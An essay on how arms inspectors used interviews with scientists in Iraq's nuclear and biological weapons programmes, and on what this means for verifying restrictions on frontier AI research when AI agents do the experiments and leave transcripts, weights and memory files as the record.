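# Interviewing scientists and challenge inspections when AI agents do the research

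## What inspectors learn from scientists, and where knowledge sits when AI does the work

Interviews with scientists are a standard tool of arms inspection. To check whether a state has kept an agreement, inspectors compare its declaration, the official account it gives of its own activities, with satellite pictures, samples, purchase records, documents and the answers of people who did the work. An interview is planned questioning of a named person. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq in 2002 and 2003, distinguishes it from conversations with managers and department heads during a site visit. Proposals for international limits on AI research now include interviews too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors interview high-risk researchers to find out whether they did restricted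 work after the restrictions took effect. It cites as precedent the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to interview a facility's staff.

Suppose a laboratory has trained an AI model that performs far better than expected given the computing power used, and an inspector asks the researcher in charge how the training method works. She answers that she wrote two paragraphs of instructions, that AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps, with tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster) ran several hundred experiments over nine days, and that one recipe performed best. She can show the inspector the recipe, but she says she doesn't know why it works or what the agents tried first, because she only read the summary. She may be telling the truth. An inspector who got that answer from an Iraqi engineer in the 1990s would have asked to speak to someone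 who did know, but in this case there may be no such person.

### The inspections in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Much of what is known about questioning scientists from a hidden weapons programme comes from Iraq. After the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear programme, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), inspected the biological, chemical and missile programmes. Iraq hid a great deal from both, and in the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed equipment and documents. In August 1995 Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, the president's son-in-law and the supervisor of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. To pre-empt whatever he might reveal, Iraq made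 new declarations, handed over large quantities of documents and gave inspectors access to all the relevant staff, according to *Timeline Iraq* (Baute 2004), a history by the head of the IAEA's Iraq office. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker 1996) estimates that Iraq released about 40 tons of material from a chicken farm outside Baghdad, including prohibited hardware. Kamel later returned to Iraq and was killed. UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. The next inspections began on 27 November 2002, according to *Iraq* (Squassoni 2003), a briefing for the US Congress. The IAEA and UNMOVIC, which the Security Council had created in 1999 to replace UNSCOM, carried them out until both withdrew in March 2003, just before the invasion.

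### What an interview can yield

In a 1999 United Nations report on its disarmament work, UNSCOM listed interviews with Iraqi personnel among the five main forms of that work. It had little choice but to rely on them, because when it began in 1991 it knew almost nothing about Iraq's weapons programmes, and Iraq had already removed nearly all the relevant documents from its declared sites.

Interviews most commonly helped inspectors fill in part of an organisation chart. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) describes how staff revealed whom they reported to, what directives they had received, which other establishments they dealt with and who else took part. More than 2,000 managers, scientists, engineers and technicians had worked directly on the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and inspectors learned of most of them from documents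 and interviews. Gaps in the chart were also useful evidence. Iraq at first declared only ten scientists in its biological programme. Tucker writes that UNSCOM noticed there seemed to be nobody between the top officials and the technical staff, inferred that Iraq was hiding people, and eventually counted more than 150.

Directives also help inspectors establish intent. Much of the equipment in a weapons programme has civilian uses too, so a fermenter or a machine tool does not by itself show what its owner wanted it for, but someone who received the directive can explain its purpose. Iraq evidently wanted to protect this knowledge. UNMOVIC lists shielding senior decision-makers and the military doctrine behind the weapons among Iraq's likely motives for concealment.

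Inspectors also learn about technical methods from scientists and engineers. A manager can usually give a project's budget and dates, but the engineer who changed a drawing may be the only person who knows the reason for an odd dimension. UNMOVIC judged access to all categories of staff critical for establishing the technical details of Iraq's programmes. It complained that Iraq controlled this access and often claimed that the people UNMOVIC sought were dead or abroad.

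Failed attempts are harder to learn about from documents, because few people report their own failures candidly. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations that PNNL, an American national laboratory, recorded with former inspectors, one inspector recalls that Iraqi reports described good progress, as reports in any business do, but the people who had done the work turned out not to understand it very well. Talking to them let the IAEA correct the record of what Iraq had achieved and distinguish real lack of progress from lack of progress that Iraq had invented to hide something. The same inspector describes two teams that should have worked together but said they had not. The inspectors asked repeatedly and did not believe the answer until they sat both teams down at one table and saw how much they hated each other. A document probably could not have settled the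 question, which mattered because a programme's failures indicate how far it got and how long a restart would take.

Iraq coached its people before interviews, but their statements still contradicted each other. UNMOVIC credits these contradictions with exposing gaps in cover stories and showing inspectors where to go or whom to question next. Inspectors therefore interviewed everyone from managers to security guards and support staff about the same events. Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, attributes important breakthroughs to repeated interviews over several years, in which questioners kept returning to inconsistencies that outside evidence had revealed. For the nerve agent VX, interviews helped to find the gaps in Iraq's declarations, but inspectors needed purchasing data to show that Iraq had bought the ingredients and chemical analysis to find the traces.

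These are inspectors' judgements of their own work, so one might discount them a little, though UNMOVIC was frank about the failures. Many inspectors asked vague questions in the hope of a revealing answer and rarely got one. When interviewers compared notes afterwards, they found they had understood the same answers very differently. UNMOVIC concluded that questioners need a thorough knowledge of the subject and a plan of who will ask what.

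*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects employees to reveal violations unintentionally in interviews, unlike whistleblowers, who mean to reveal them. It suggests protecting trade secrets by limiting questions to a narrow scope agreed beforehand. Inspectors would miss some leads this way, but the loss may be tolerable provided that they can still follow up on inconsistent answers. If Iraq is a guide, they would lose little, because unfocused questions yielded little there.

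Inspectors' questions call for different kinds of knowledge. A person needs only to have been part of the organisation to say who gave an order, in which building and for what purpose, and the researcher in the imagined interview could answer all of that. To explain a method or describe what failed, a person needs to have done the work or at least followed it closely. Inspectors also look for contradictions between witnesses, which requires more than one witness. Two thousand people cannot all keep a false story consistent, but a project with one researcher and several hundred agents has only one human witness, so inspectors have no other person's account to compare with hers.

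### Know-how in delegated research

The engineer has know-how that the manager lacks. Know-how is practical knowledge of how to make a method work, including what failed and why, and much of it is never written down. In an ordinary laboratory, the people who run the experiments pick it up more or less as a by-product, because they see a run diverge, try a fix, and remember it next time.

Delegated research, in which a person sets the goal and AI agents design, run or interpret the experiments, breaks that link. For example, a researcher might ask agents to find a way to train a model to a given standard with half the computing power. An agent reads the existing training code and proposes a change, such as a different order for the training texts. It edits the code, runs a small trial on the cluster, and keeps or drops the change depending on the result. Other agents do the same in parallel.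 After some hundreds of rounds, one agent combines the changes that helped, runs a larger trial and writes a summary. The researcher may have watched closely and questioned every step, or may have only read a two-page summary at the end. Either way, a person or an agent has drawn conclusions from the experiments, and an inspector needs to know where those conclusions are now held.

The knowledge that inspectors want may be in the researcher's head, as any proposal for interviews assumes, including the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Otherwise, it may be in the agents' weights, the stored records of their runs, or the model that the project produced.

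### The agents' weights

Model weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how an AI model behaves. They can be stored in a file, which anyone with access can copy. A capable research agent's weights give it a general ability to do a certain kind of research. If a laboratory wiped every record of the project above and lost every employee who had heard of it, it could still give the same agents the same goal. With enough computing power, the agents would probably reach a workable method again, though perhaps a different one.

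In Iraq, the nearest equivalent to AI agents was the scientists themselves. Tucker quotes a senior IAEA official who conceded that blueprints and computer codes might still be hidden and that the experts remained, but was reassured that the industrial plant they would need was in ruins. That reassurance partly applies to agents, since they cannot train much without a computing cluster. But agents are harder to track than experts. Inspectors can at least keep a list of experts and ask where each one is working, whereas an agent's file can be copied any number of times and the copies can all work at once.

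An agent's weights are poor evidence of what the inspected party (the state or organisation whose compliance inspectors are checking) has done. Finding them shows that the party could have done restricted research, but not that it did, and many companies that have done nothing wrong may use the same agent. The inspected party may not even have the weights if it rents the agent from a supplier over the internet.

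### Transcripts and memory files

A project's history is in its transcripts, which are the stored records of its agents' runs. Each transcript contains the instructions the agent received, its written reasoning (the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts or answers), the commands it gave to its tools, and the results. Many agents also keep memory files, which are notes that one run leaves for later runs or for other agents. A note might record that a certain setting makes training unstable above a certain size.

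For an inspector interested in failures, an agent's transcript could be better than anything available in Iraq. Engineers there wrote up their successes and left the rest to memory, whereas the transcript records an agent's dead ends by default, in order and with times attached. The written reasoning may not give the actual reasons for each step, so the commands and their results are firmer evidence than the explanation around them.

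Transcripts have the same weakness as other documents, in that the inspected party usually holds them. UNMOVIC found that documents are easy to destroy, hide, withhold and forge, and it doubted that inspections alone, however fast, could prevent this. Deletion does more damage in delegated research than it did in Iraq. When Iraq burned its papers in 1991, the people who had written them were still alive, and inspectors could interview them four years later. If a laboratory deletes the transcripts of a project that nobody followed, it deletes the only account of what the agents tried. Records held by outside parties are a partial remedy. UNMOVIC noted that inspectors might still be able to obtain papers from foreign suppliers and banks when they could not obtain those in Iraq. Similarly, a company that rents out agents or computing power may keep records that its customer has erased.

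### The finished model

The project produces a second set of weights, those of the newly trained model, which may embody a method that nobody has described. Suppose the agents chose the mixture of training texts by testing a thousand mixtures and keeping whatever raised the score. The result is an exact list of proportions. Anyone who has the list can repeat the training, but it does not explain why this mixture works better than similar ones, and possibly no agent ever wrote down a reason. In that case, a researcher who says she can show the recipe but cannot explain it is giving a complete answer.

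If the list disappears too, the trained model remains. Inspectors can measure what it can do and compare that with the declared computing power and methods. If the model is much more capable than those would explain, they have reason to look further. Working out the training recipe from the weights is far harder, and no routine procedure exists for it. A competent engineer can learn a good deal about how a machine was built by taking it apart, but less about how a model was trained by examining its several hundred billion weights.

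### Why the agent is not the missing witness

An inspector who cannot get an explanation from the researcher might want to ask the agent that did the work. But a model normally has no memory of runs made after its training, because ordinary use does not change the weights set in training. During a run, the agent works from text that includes its instructions, the results so far and its own earlier reasoning. That text is lost when the run ends unless software has saved it, and a new session with the same model starts without it.

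If an inspector opens a new session and asks why the agents dropped a particular method in March, the model can only infer an answer from what it knows about methods of that type. The answer may well be right, because the same weights produced the original decision and may produce similar reasoning again, but the model has no access to the decision itself. Baute writes that before August 1995, Iraq tended to offer the IAEA only a "spokesperson" in each technical area, someone who could talk about the work without having done it. A new session of the same model is in that position even when the inspected party is trying to help.

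If the inspector loads the transcript or memory files from a project into the session, the model can answer questions from them, and the inspector can check its answers against the same records. A developer may also have trained a later model on transcripts of earlier projects, so some of the history may be stored in its weights. Without the transcripts, an inspector would have trouble telling whether the model was recalling that history or guessing well.

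## Iraq's centrifuge programme: two years with spokespersons, five minutes with the designer

The IAEA spent 1991 to 1998 establishing how close Iraq had come to a nuclear weapon. Resolution 687 entitled it to question anyone, but Iraq was slow to put forward the people who had built its uranium centrifuges. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a narrow tube so fast that the molecules with heavier uranium move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235, the kind needed for a bomb. One machine separates very little, so a plant passes the gas through hundreds or thousands of them in turn.

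*Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) dates the start of the centrifuge work to August 1987 and its real progress to the arrival of German help a year later. Albright took part in the inspections and interviewed Iraqis and Germans who had been involved in the programme. In August 1988 a German centrifuge expert gave the Iraqis two secret assembly drawings in Baghdad. Detailed drawings of parts, about 70 classified reports and some components followed. Another German supplied rotors, the tubes that spin, and helped to assemble the first prototype in 1990. Within months a test rotor was turning at up to 60,000 revolutions a minute. Iraq was still a few years away from a working plant when it took its test machines apart and hid them at the end of 1990.

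Iraq's first declaration after the war was a few paragraphs long and left all of this out, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023), a review by a former deputy leader of the IAEA's Iraq team. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) records that Iraq admitted to centrifuge work on 7 July 1991, after inspectors had photographed equipment for a different enrichment method being driven away from a military camp. According to a United Nations report on the next inspection, Iraq had told the previous team hardly anything about the size of the centrifuge programme, so getting even an outline of it became a priority.

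### The man who knew the design

The story of the designer comes from "Access to Individuals", one of the conversations PNNL recorded with IAEA veterans. In it, a colleague called Laura interviews Rich Hooper and Jacques Baute. Hooper, a statistician by training, joined the inspections in July 1991 and went on fifteen of them. Baute joined as a weapons expert, worked on Iraq full time from 1994 and later led the team.

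Hooper recalls that in July 1991 the inspectors had a single design for the Iraqi centrifuge. The team included some of the world's best centrifuge experts, but they could not fit some of the details together. The machine seemed to be something between two known types. Iraq took two years to produce the man who knew the design, and he cleared up the confusion in five minutes.

These experts were probably as well placed as any outsiders could be. Kelley explains that the IAEA had no centrifuge specialists of its own and borrowed them from the United States and from Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, the three partners in the enrichment company Urenco. Some of the drawings Iraq had acquired described early versions of Urenco's machines. But Albright reports that the drawings covered parts from several models and left out some specifications, which Iraq had to work out without foreign help.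 If the design in Hooper's story was a similar mixture, knowing the original machines would have helped the experts understand only part of it. The rest depended on choices that somebody in Iraq had made, and the drawing would show the results of those choices but not the reasons for them.

Hooper also judges that the roughly four years of work on the centrifuge programme could have taken about four months if the inspectors had met the right people at the start. Baute agrees. Their retrospective estimate is hard to test, because documents arrived along with the engineers. The papers Iraq handed over after Kamel's defection in August 1995 included many drawings of centrifuge prototypes and an almost complete series of the 1,572 technical reports issued by the main nuclear weapons project, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to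 Iraq* (1996). If Iraq had been willing to send its engineers in 1991, it would probably have sent the drawings too, and the drawings would have accounted for some of the time saved. The five minutes with the designer are better evidence for the value of an interview, because the inspectors already had the drawing when they met him.

The dates in the two men's accounts do not quite match. Two years from July 1991 is mid-1993, but Baute says progress on centrifuges came only after August 1995. Perhaps one engineer explained one design in 1993 while Iraq kept hiding the rest of the programme. Neither man names the designer or says which details he explained.

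A legal right to interview people did little to speed up the work in Iraq. Elsewhere in the PNNL conversations, Hooper compares Iraq with South Africa, which gave up its nuclear weapons voluntarily and let the IAEA check. South Africa made its plant workers and scientists available, and Hooper says that without that kind of cooperation he would have had no chance of reconstructing fifteen years of uranium enrichment, even with very detailed operating records. Iraq was legally obliged to produce its people, but did so slowly and painfully. Hooper concluded that access to people depended on cooperation, whatever the law required. When the IAEA drew up stronger inspection rules for all countries in the mid-1990s, it discussed a right of access to individuals at length but left it out because it could find no wording that would not conflict with national constitutions.

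### How spokespersons made things worse

Until August 1995, Iraq offered inspectors spokespersons who had been briefed on centrifuges but who, in Baute's words, "did not really know what they were talking about". Baute complains in the PNNL recording that, besides wasting the inspectors' time, they introduced inconsistencies that would never have arisen if the inspectors had spoken to the right people.

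A briefing prepares a spokesperson only for the questions that officials expect. Suppose an inspector asks about the width of a bearing, gets the prepared answer, and then asks why an earlier drawing shows a different width. The designer would remember changing it, but a spokesperson has to refuse to answer or improvise. An improvised answer is likely to contradict another drawing or what a colleague said last month. Inspectors have to follow up this contradiction like any other, and they may need several more meetings to find that it came from a guess. Baute thinks both sides lost time in this way, and that Iraq would have served its own interests by sending people who knew the answers, at least where it had nothing to hide.

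The inspectors could often tell when somebody was reciting. Hooper remembers the official Iraq first assigned to the centrifuge questions as a decent man who began to sweat whenever he started on the official line. The inspectors used to tease him and tell him to put his notes away. Baute conducted dozens of interviews and made it a rule never to tell anyone they were lying, because the person he was interviewing was on duty. He tried instead to separate what people knew from what officials had asked them to say.

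However, reluctance to meet inspectors was a poor guide to whether Iraq was hiding something. Iraqi officials once apologised repeatedly to Baute because a man he had asked to see did not want to meet him, which could have been an excuse. When the two finally met, the man was furious and berated Baute throughout, and Baute came away convinced that he had not wanted to come.

Iraq had another reason to keep its centrifuge engineers away from inspectors. They had done most of their work at Rashdiya, a site on the northern edge of Baghdad that Iraq did not want to reveal. In the 1995 UNSCOM/IAEA interview with Kamel, the head of the IAEA team asked why Iraq had admitted to the centrifuge project but refused to disclose where it had developed the machines. Unlike someone who had never seen the site, an engineer from Rashdiya would have had trouble describing his tests without describing the building.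 Albright reports that it contained two test pits with concrete walls 40 centimetres thick, in case a heavy centrifuge broke loose at full speed.

### What the people who did the work supplied

After August 1995 the IAEA could take an Iraqi report and question anyone who had worked on it. The corrected progress reports and the story of the two feuding teams both come from Baute's account of these conversations. It was hard to separate real failures from invented ones, because a government hiding a successful project will also say that it failed.

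The details of a failure help inspectors tell a designer from a spokesperson, since a real failure tends to have consequences they can check. Albright gives an example from Iraq's first, cruder type of centrifuge, which would not reach its intended speed. The engineers learned why only after buying a sophisticated balancing machine from a German company. Iraqi workshops had cut the spinning parts badly and left them unbalanced. After the engineers corrected this, the centrifuge passed 50,000 revolutions a minute. An account like that gives an inspector a supplier to write to, a machine to look for and a date by which the tests should have improved. A spokesperson who has learned only that the early tests went badly offers much less to check.

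Baute does not say which two teams hated each other, but he may mean the two sides of a split that Albright describes. In August 1987 the group that later built the centrifuges left Iraq's main nuclear research centre for Rashdiya. Inspectors mainly blamed a personality clash between the group's leader, Mahdi al Ubeidy, and Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who ran the nuclear weapons programme. Khidhir Hamza, a senior official in the programme, instead told Albright that Ubeidy had boasted to Kamel that he could separate uranium, failed when Kamel told him to prove it, and blamed Jaffar for not supporting him. Albright could not fully settle which version was right. Either one would give an inspector an ordinary explanation for why two related groups had shared so little, without requiring a hidden third project.

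Inspectors sometimes needed documents to correct what they had learned from interviews. Besides centrifuges, Iraq had put great effort into electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to bend beams of uranium so that the lighter atoms curve more sharply and land in a separate collector. In 1991 Iraqi officials declared that some of these machines had an "availability" of 35 percent. Inspectors first took this to mean that the machines ran at their design performance for about a third of the time. Albright later worked through monthly progress reports that inspectors had seized in Baghdad and found that the Iraqis used "availability" to mean the share of a run that a machine spent collecting uranium, however little it collected. He calculated that the machines had achieved the equivalent of full design performance for only about 15 percent of 1990.

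Jaffar had also led inspectors to believe that his engineers had solved many of the problems with starting and running the machines, while the monthly reports recorded one breakdown after another. He ran the programme rather than merely speaking for it, and knew it as well as anyone, but he was proud of it and told inspectors that it matched or would soon surpass the American original. Albright therefore found a witness too rosy, whereas Baute had found this problem in documents. The kind of document may explain the difference, since people write formal reports to tell superiors what has gone well, but a monthly record of runs and faults is useful to engineers only if it is fairly honest.

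Even an honest record can leave the purpose of an action unclear. Iraq's production records show that one machine made a few grams of highly enriched uranium in 1989 and that no more followed. Hamza said the operators had raised the enrichment by accepting a tiny output, as a trick to quieten critics of Jaffar's late and struggling programme. Albright found that the records fitted this explanation, but a reader could hardly have worked it out from them alone and might have suspected a breakthrough that Iraq then concealed.

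### Which findings depended on interviews

Inspectors uncovered the electromagnetic programme largely without willing witnesses. On their first mission they noticed that a site called Tarmiya, which Iraq said made transformers, had a huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets. According to Thorne, experts who had worked on the American wartime programme then studied photographs of the buildings. A former inspector recalls in the PNNL conversations that one expert sorted the pictures into two piles and said Iraq had meant to enrich uranium partway in one hall and finish in the other. The second mission photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment away. Iraq's declaration of July 1991 came after these discoveries, and the Iraqis then confirmed the expert's reading of the photographs.

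Former inspectors disagree about how much environmental samples contributed. These were mostly swipes, cloths wiped over a surface to pick up particles too small to see. Baute says the samples cornered Iraqi officials by revealing traces of nuclear material at Tarmiya. Kelley thinks they added little, and points out that contamination at the IAEA produced false results that led to wrong accusations against Iraq. Hooper calls the samples important but limited, and says they linked equipment that inspectors dug up in the desert to the buildings where Iraq had used it. Swipes could detect less of the centrifuge work because, Albright reports, Iraq ran uranium gas through only one test stand and mixed the slightly enriched product back in with the rest.

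In September 1991 inspectors raided two office buildings in Baghdad and seized thousands of pages proving that Iraq had been designing a weapon, including a progress report on it. Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a car park for days for refusing to return the documents. But the IAEA (1995) reported that the papers contained nothing about centrifuge research apart from some signs that it had begun in mid-1987. This largely explains why spokespersons could hold up the centrifuge inquiry for so long. Inspectors could eventually show a witness Iraq's own monthly figures for the electromagnetic machines, but they had very little to show anyone about centrifuges.

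Purchase records filled some of that gap. Iraq had built most of its electromagnetic programme itself, but centrifuges required materials and machines that it could only buy abroad. Inspectors noted the model and serial number of every relevant machine they found and wrote to the manufacturer through its government. If they had found one machine and the company replied that it had sold Iraq five, they went back to Baghdad and asked where the other four were. Hooper recalls that sanctions had stranded a machine for winding carbon-fibre rotors in an Austrian warehouse, and that resin from it exactly matched the resin in rotors from Iraq. In May 1994, the IAEA began searching for another winding machine, starting from published information. Inspectors traced it from Switzerland through Singapore to Jordan, where they located it in November 1995.

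In 1991, Iraqi officials denied that Iraq had done any laser enrichment work. In May 1994 other governments told the IAEA that it had, and that summer inspectors confronted the officials in interviews. The officials kept denying it for four days before they admitted it. Without the tip, the inspectors would not have known to press them.

Even the real engineers were least useful on Iraq's plans for the future. In 1991 Iraq declared that its centrifuge factory would have made 200 machines a year, but in 1996 it said 1,000, rising to 4,000. The official plan was to have 1,000 centrifuges running in 1994, but the head of the programme told Albright that this was unlikely before 1997 or 1998. Albright believed that the engineers sincerely doubted the official date. However, they had no documents to show him in support, and the amount of foreign equipment and expertise reaching Iraq before the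 war suggested faster progress. Iraq also claimed to have done little with a more advanced design, three metres long, although it had raised a roof and enlarged doors at Rashdiya to fit machines of that size.

The inspectors had made some of these questions harder to answer. In 1991 they feared that the Security Council might end the inspections within months, so they began destroying equipment quickly. Kelley regrets that they destroyed carbon-fibre rotors before anyone had studied them properly, because the rotors would have shown how Iraq's designs had developed. The inspectors then had fewer objects against which to check the engineers' accounts. Iraqi officials sometimes refused to answer questions about destroyed equipment, saying the inspectors should have known what they were destroying.

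Each kind of evidence helped inspectors get more from the others. Baute writes that the IAEA came to understand Iraq's system for filing reports well enough to persuade officials to hand over missing ones. Iraq's declaration grew from 72 pages in 1992 to more than a thousand in 1996 as inspectors kept asking about its gaps. By 1998 the IAEA could report a "technically coherent picture" with no significant discrepancies, though it warned that some uncertainty was inevitable. Some documents and centrifuge parts were still missing, and Baute says in the PNNL conversations that the former head of the centrifuge programme gave them to the American-led coalition after the 2003 invasion. The IAEA had assessed the programme correctly and was right to list those items as unresolved, but it had failed to obtain them despite years of access to the right people.

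### When a witness cannot explain the work

When an Iraqi witness could not explain the centrifuge, inspectors had good reason to suspect that they were interviewing the wrong person. Somebody in Iraq had taken the German drawings, decided what to combine and settled the dimensions that the drawings left open. That required understanding a fair amount of the design, and in 1991 the work was only a year or two old. Somebody could almost certainly answer the inspectors' questions, so they could ask for the man who had done the work even if they didn't know his name.

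Even in Iraq, a poor explanation did not prove that someone had not done the work. Baute met people who had done it and still did not understand it very well. Some of the reasons behind the centrifuge design had presumably never reached Iraq, because the German engineers who supplied the drawings had not explained every part. But a participant who understood little of the theory could still describe what he had tried, what had broken and who had worked beside him. A spokesperson could do that only if his briefing had covered it. When research is delegated to AI agents, the person who set the goal may be unable to explain the method or say what failed, and may still be the right person to interview.

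## Iraq's biological and chemical weapons: testimony tested against material evidence

UNSCOM's inspectors dealt directly with Rihab Taha, the British-educated microbiologist who had run Iraq's main biological weapons production site, and questioned her colleagues. The IAEA, by contrast, had to wait years to meet Iraq's centrifuge designer. But the biological weapons scientists had orders to give false answers. Nasir Hindawi, a former head of the programme, told CNN in 2003 that he had instructions to call the site peaceful, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which summarises a paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack. Inspectors therefore had to check what the scientists told them against material evidence, such as deliveries, equipment and bacteria.

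### One admitted site

In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons. In August it told the first biological inspection team that only one site, Salman Pak, had taken part in military research. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* recounts that by then Iraq had cleaned its production sites, removed the records, renovated buildings and prepared cover stories. Two weeks before the inspectors arrived at Salman Pak, Tucker writes, the Iraqis tore down the buildings that had held fermenters and a chamber for testing aerosols on animals. They told the inspectors that wartime bombing had destroyed all the documents.

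Iraq's main biological weapons production site was Al Hakam, in the desert southwest of Baghdad. Iraq built it within ten months in 1988 without foreign contractors, so no outside builder could describe it. In May 1991 Iraq listed it as a plant for the future production of vaccines or single-cell protein (microbes grown as animal feed). Inspectors first went there in September 1991 and found it odd that air-defence units surrounded the plant, that its bunker-like buildings stood far apart, and that the product made little economic sense. But laboratory tests of several samples from the equipment found no biological warfare agent, and further visits in 1992, 1993 and 1994 turned up no proof either.

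The cover story lasted partly because the inspectors assumed that an anthrax factory would have strong containment, such as sealed rooms and filtered air to keep germs from escaping. Al Hakam had very little. A 1994 inspection report, summarised in CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, concluded that the site therefore could not make biological weapons. It added that UNSCOM now knew everything about Iraq's biological activities, apart from technical omissions and oversights. Hindawi said that the inspectors "were not fooled", but judging by this report, some of them were.

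Tucker, who inspected Al Hakam in February 1995, believes that Iraq deliberately left out the containment equipment to mislead inspectors. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* puts more blame on the inspectors, who judged Iraq by the safety standards of developed countries. A few ordinary questions about working habits might have corrected this mistake. Yang's *Biological Inspections in Iraq* describes a 1998 inspection at which a senior Iraqi scientist handled bacteria at an open bench without gloves or a mask. When the inspectors asked about this, a colleague said they never took precautions for that kind of procedure. In 1991, Iraqi officials probably would not have thought to prepare a false answer to such a question.

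### What the scientists gave away

By 1995 inspectors were questioning Al Hakam's scientists for hours in Baghdad hotels, always with a government minder in the room. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze*, the minders coughed, gestured and caught the scientists' eyes to stop them from revealing too much. Some scientists still could not explain the details of their supposedly legitimate jobs. Others changed their stories midway, one after ducking under the table several times. Taha smashed a chair after a difficult interview.

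Someone who falsely claims to have spent years making chicken feed also has to invent the everyday details of that work. Yang, a Chinese microbiologist, recommends asking staff how long they have worked at a site, what jobs they held before, and what problems came up and how they solved them. Earlier jobs were an awkward subject at Al Hakam, where inspectors discovered that the entire biotechnology team from Salman Pak, the one site that Iraq had linked to military research, was now working.

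Interviews also helped inspectors interpret purchase records. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, had asked governments for their records of exports to Iraq that could have both civilian and military uses. These included an order for a high-powered ventilator of the kind that French and Russian inspectors thought a biological weapons plant would need. UNSCOM then asked Iraqis about various project code names and worked out from their answers that the ventilator was meant for Al Hakam, although nobody had installed it there. This undercut the argument that Al Hakam's containment was too weak for a weapons plant, since somebody had evidently planned to strengthen it. It is the clearest case in the biological investigation of interviews giving inspectors a fact they could not get from documents alone, because only people inside the programme knew which code name belonged to which site.

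Inspectors also used interviews to learn who had controlled the weapons. UNSCOM's biological chief, Richard Spertzel, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that interviews clearly indicated the filled weapons had stayed with Iraq's special security service until they were destroyed. He also thought the service probably still ran a biological weapons programme. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had resumed one after 1991. The interviews were good evidence of who held the weapons at the time, but not that a programme still existed years later.

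### The missing growth medium

Physical evidence against Al Hakam was also accumulating. The plant supposedly made a bacterial pesticide, but an electron microscope showed that the bacteria lacked the toxin crystals that kill insects. The dried particles were also too fine to settle on crops but about the right size to float in the air and enter people's lungs. Multiple sources later told the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, that the pesticide work had been a cover for the site's equipment.

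The decisive evidence was growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria. The Middle East Policy Council dates the first breakthrough to late 1994, when UNSCOM discovered that an Iraqi state import office had bought quantities of it. Tucker reports from suppliers' figures that Iraq imported nearly 39 tonnes in 1988 alone, but UNSCOM could find only 22, leaving 17 unexplained. Kraatz-Wadsack counts all imports before 1991 and puts the total at 42 tonnes, with 20 missing.

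Iraqi officials said that hospitals had needed the medium to diagnose patients, and that the missing part had gone to four regional clinics, all of which had burned down in riots after the Gulf War. UNSCOM's analysts checked this story in three ways. Iraq's hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms of diagnostic medium a year, so 17 tonnes would have lasted them at least 85 years. Most of what Iraq had bought was also the wrong type for hospital diagnosis, though suitable for growing anthrax. Finally, medium spoils soon after opening, so hospitals buy it in packs of a kilogram or less, whereas Iraq had imported drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

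The suppliers' figures showed that growth medium had entered Iraq and that much of it was gone, but Iraq could have used it for something harmless. UNSCOM therefore also needed Iraq's explanation. Once officials named a particular use, the analysts could compare it with hospital consumption and package sizes. Tucker thinks Iraq's earlier success at deception had made it careless about preparing cover stories. Iraq may also have had few plausible ones, since hardly any civilian activity there could have used 17 tonnes.

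Inspectors could ask a researcher the same kind of question even if she does not understand what her AI agents did. She can say what a block of computing time was for without knowing why the resulting method works, and inspectors can compare her answer with the cluster's logs.

Iraq's scientists did not decide what to admit. On 5 February 1995, Saddam Hussein and his security council discussed how Ekeus might interpret the biological file, according to the Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Security Council* (1995). On 1 July, Iraq admitted that it had made biological warfare agents in bulk at Al Hakam, but still denied having put any into weapons. Iraq badly wanted the UN Security Council to lift economic sanctions, but the admission apparently led the Council to put off any thought of ending the oil embargo, according to Aita's *Iraqi Biological Arms Program Sets Back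 Lifting of Sanctions* (1995). That response is unlikely to have encouraged Iraq to disclose the rest.

### Where the cover stories held

In August 1995, after Hussein Kamel defected, Iraq admitted that it had also produced agents at a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dawrah and an agricultural research centre at Al Fudaliyah. It declared 25 missile warheads and 157 bombs filled with biological agents, and said it had destroyed them all in 1991.

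Inspectors had been visiting the vaccine plant since September 1991 and had judged it legitimate. A foreign company had built it to make vaccine, and it did so until 1990, when Iraq suspended that work to produce botulinum toxin there. Its staff could therefore describe the plant's real history and leave out a few months, which was much easier than inventing a chicken-feed business as a cover story. Foreign governments had sent UNSCOM the names of many suspected sites, but none of the sites it inspected on their advice turned out to have belonged to the programme, and the lists had omitted Al Hakam, Al Dawrah and Al Fudaliyah.

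In the autumn of 1991, UNSCOM's chemical inspectors supervised the destruction of many empty aerial bombs, some of which had black stripes and an unusual coating inside. According to UNMOVIC, the inspectors asked about the markings, and the Iraqis falsely told them that these bombs were for special chemical agents. The inspectors did not yet know the extent of the biological programme and had no reason to doubt the answer. They counted the bombs by type without recording the markings. Four years later, Iraq declared that it had made such bombs for biological agents, and UNSCOM had to ask it for video footage to check how many there had been.

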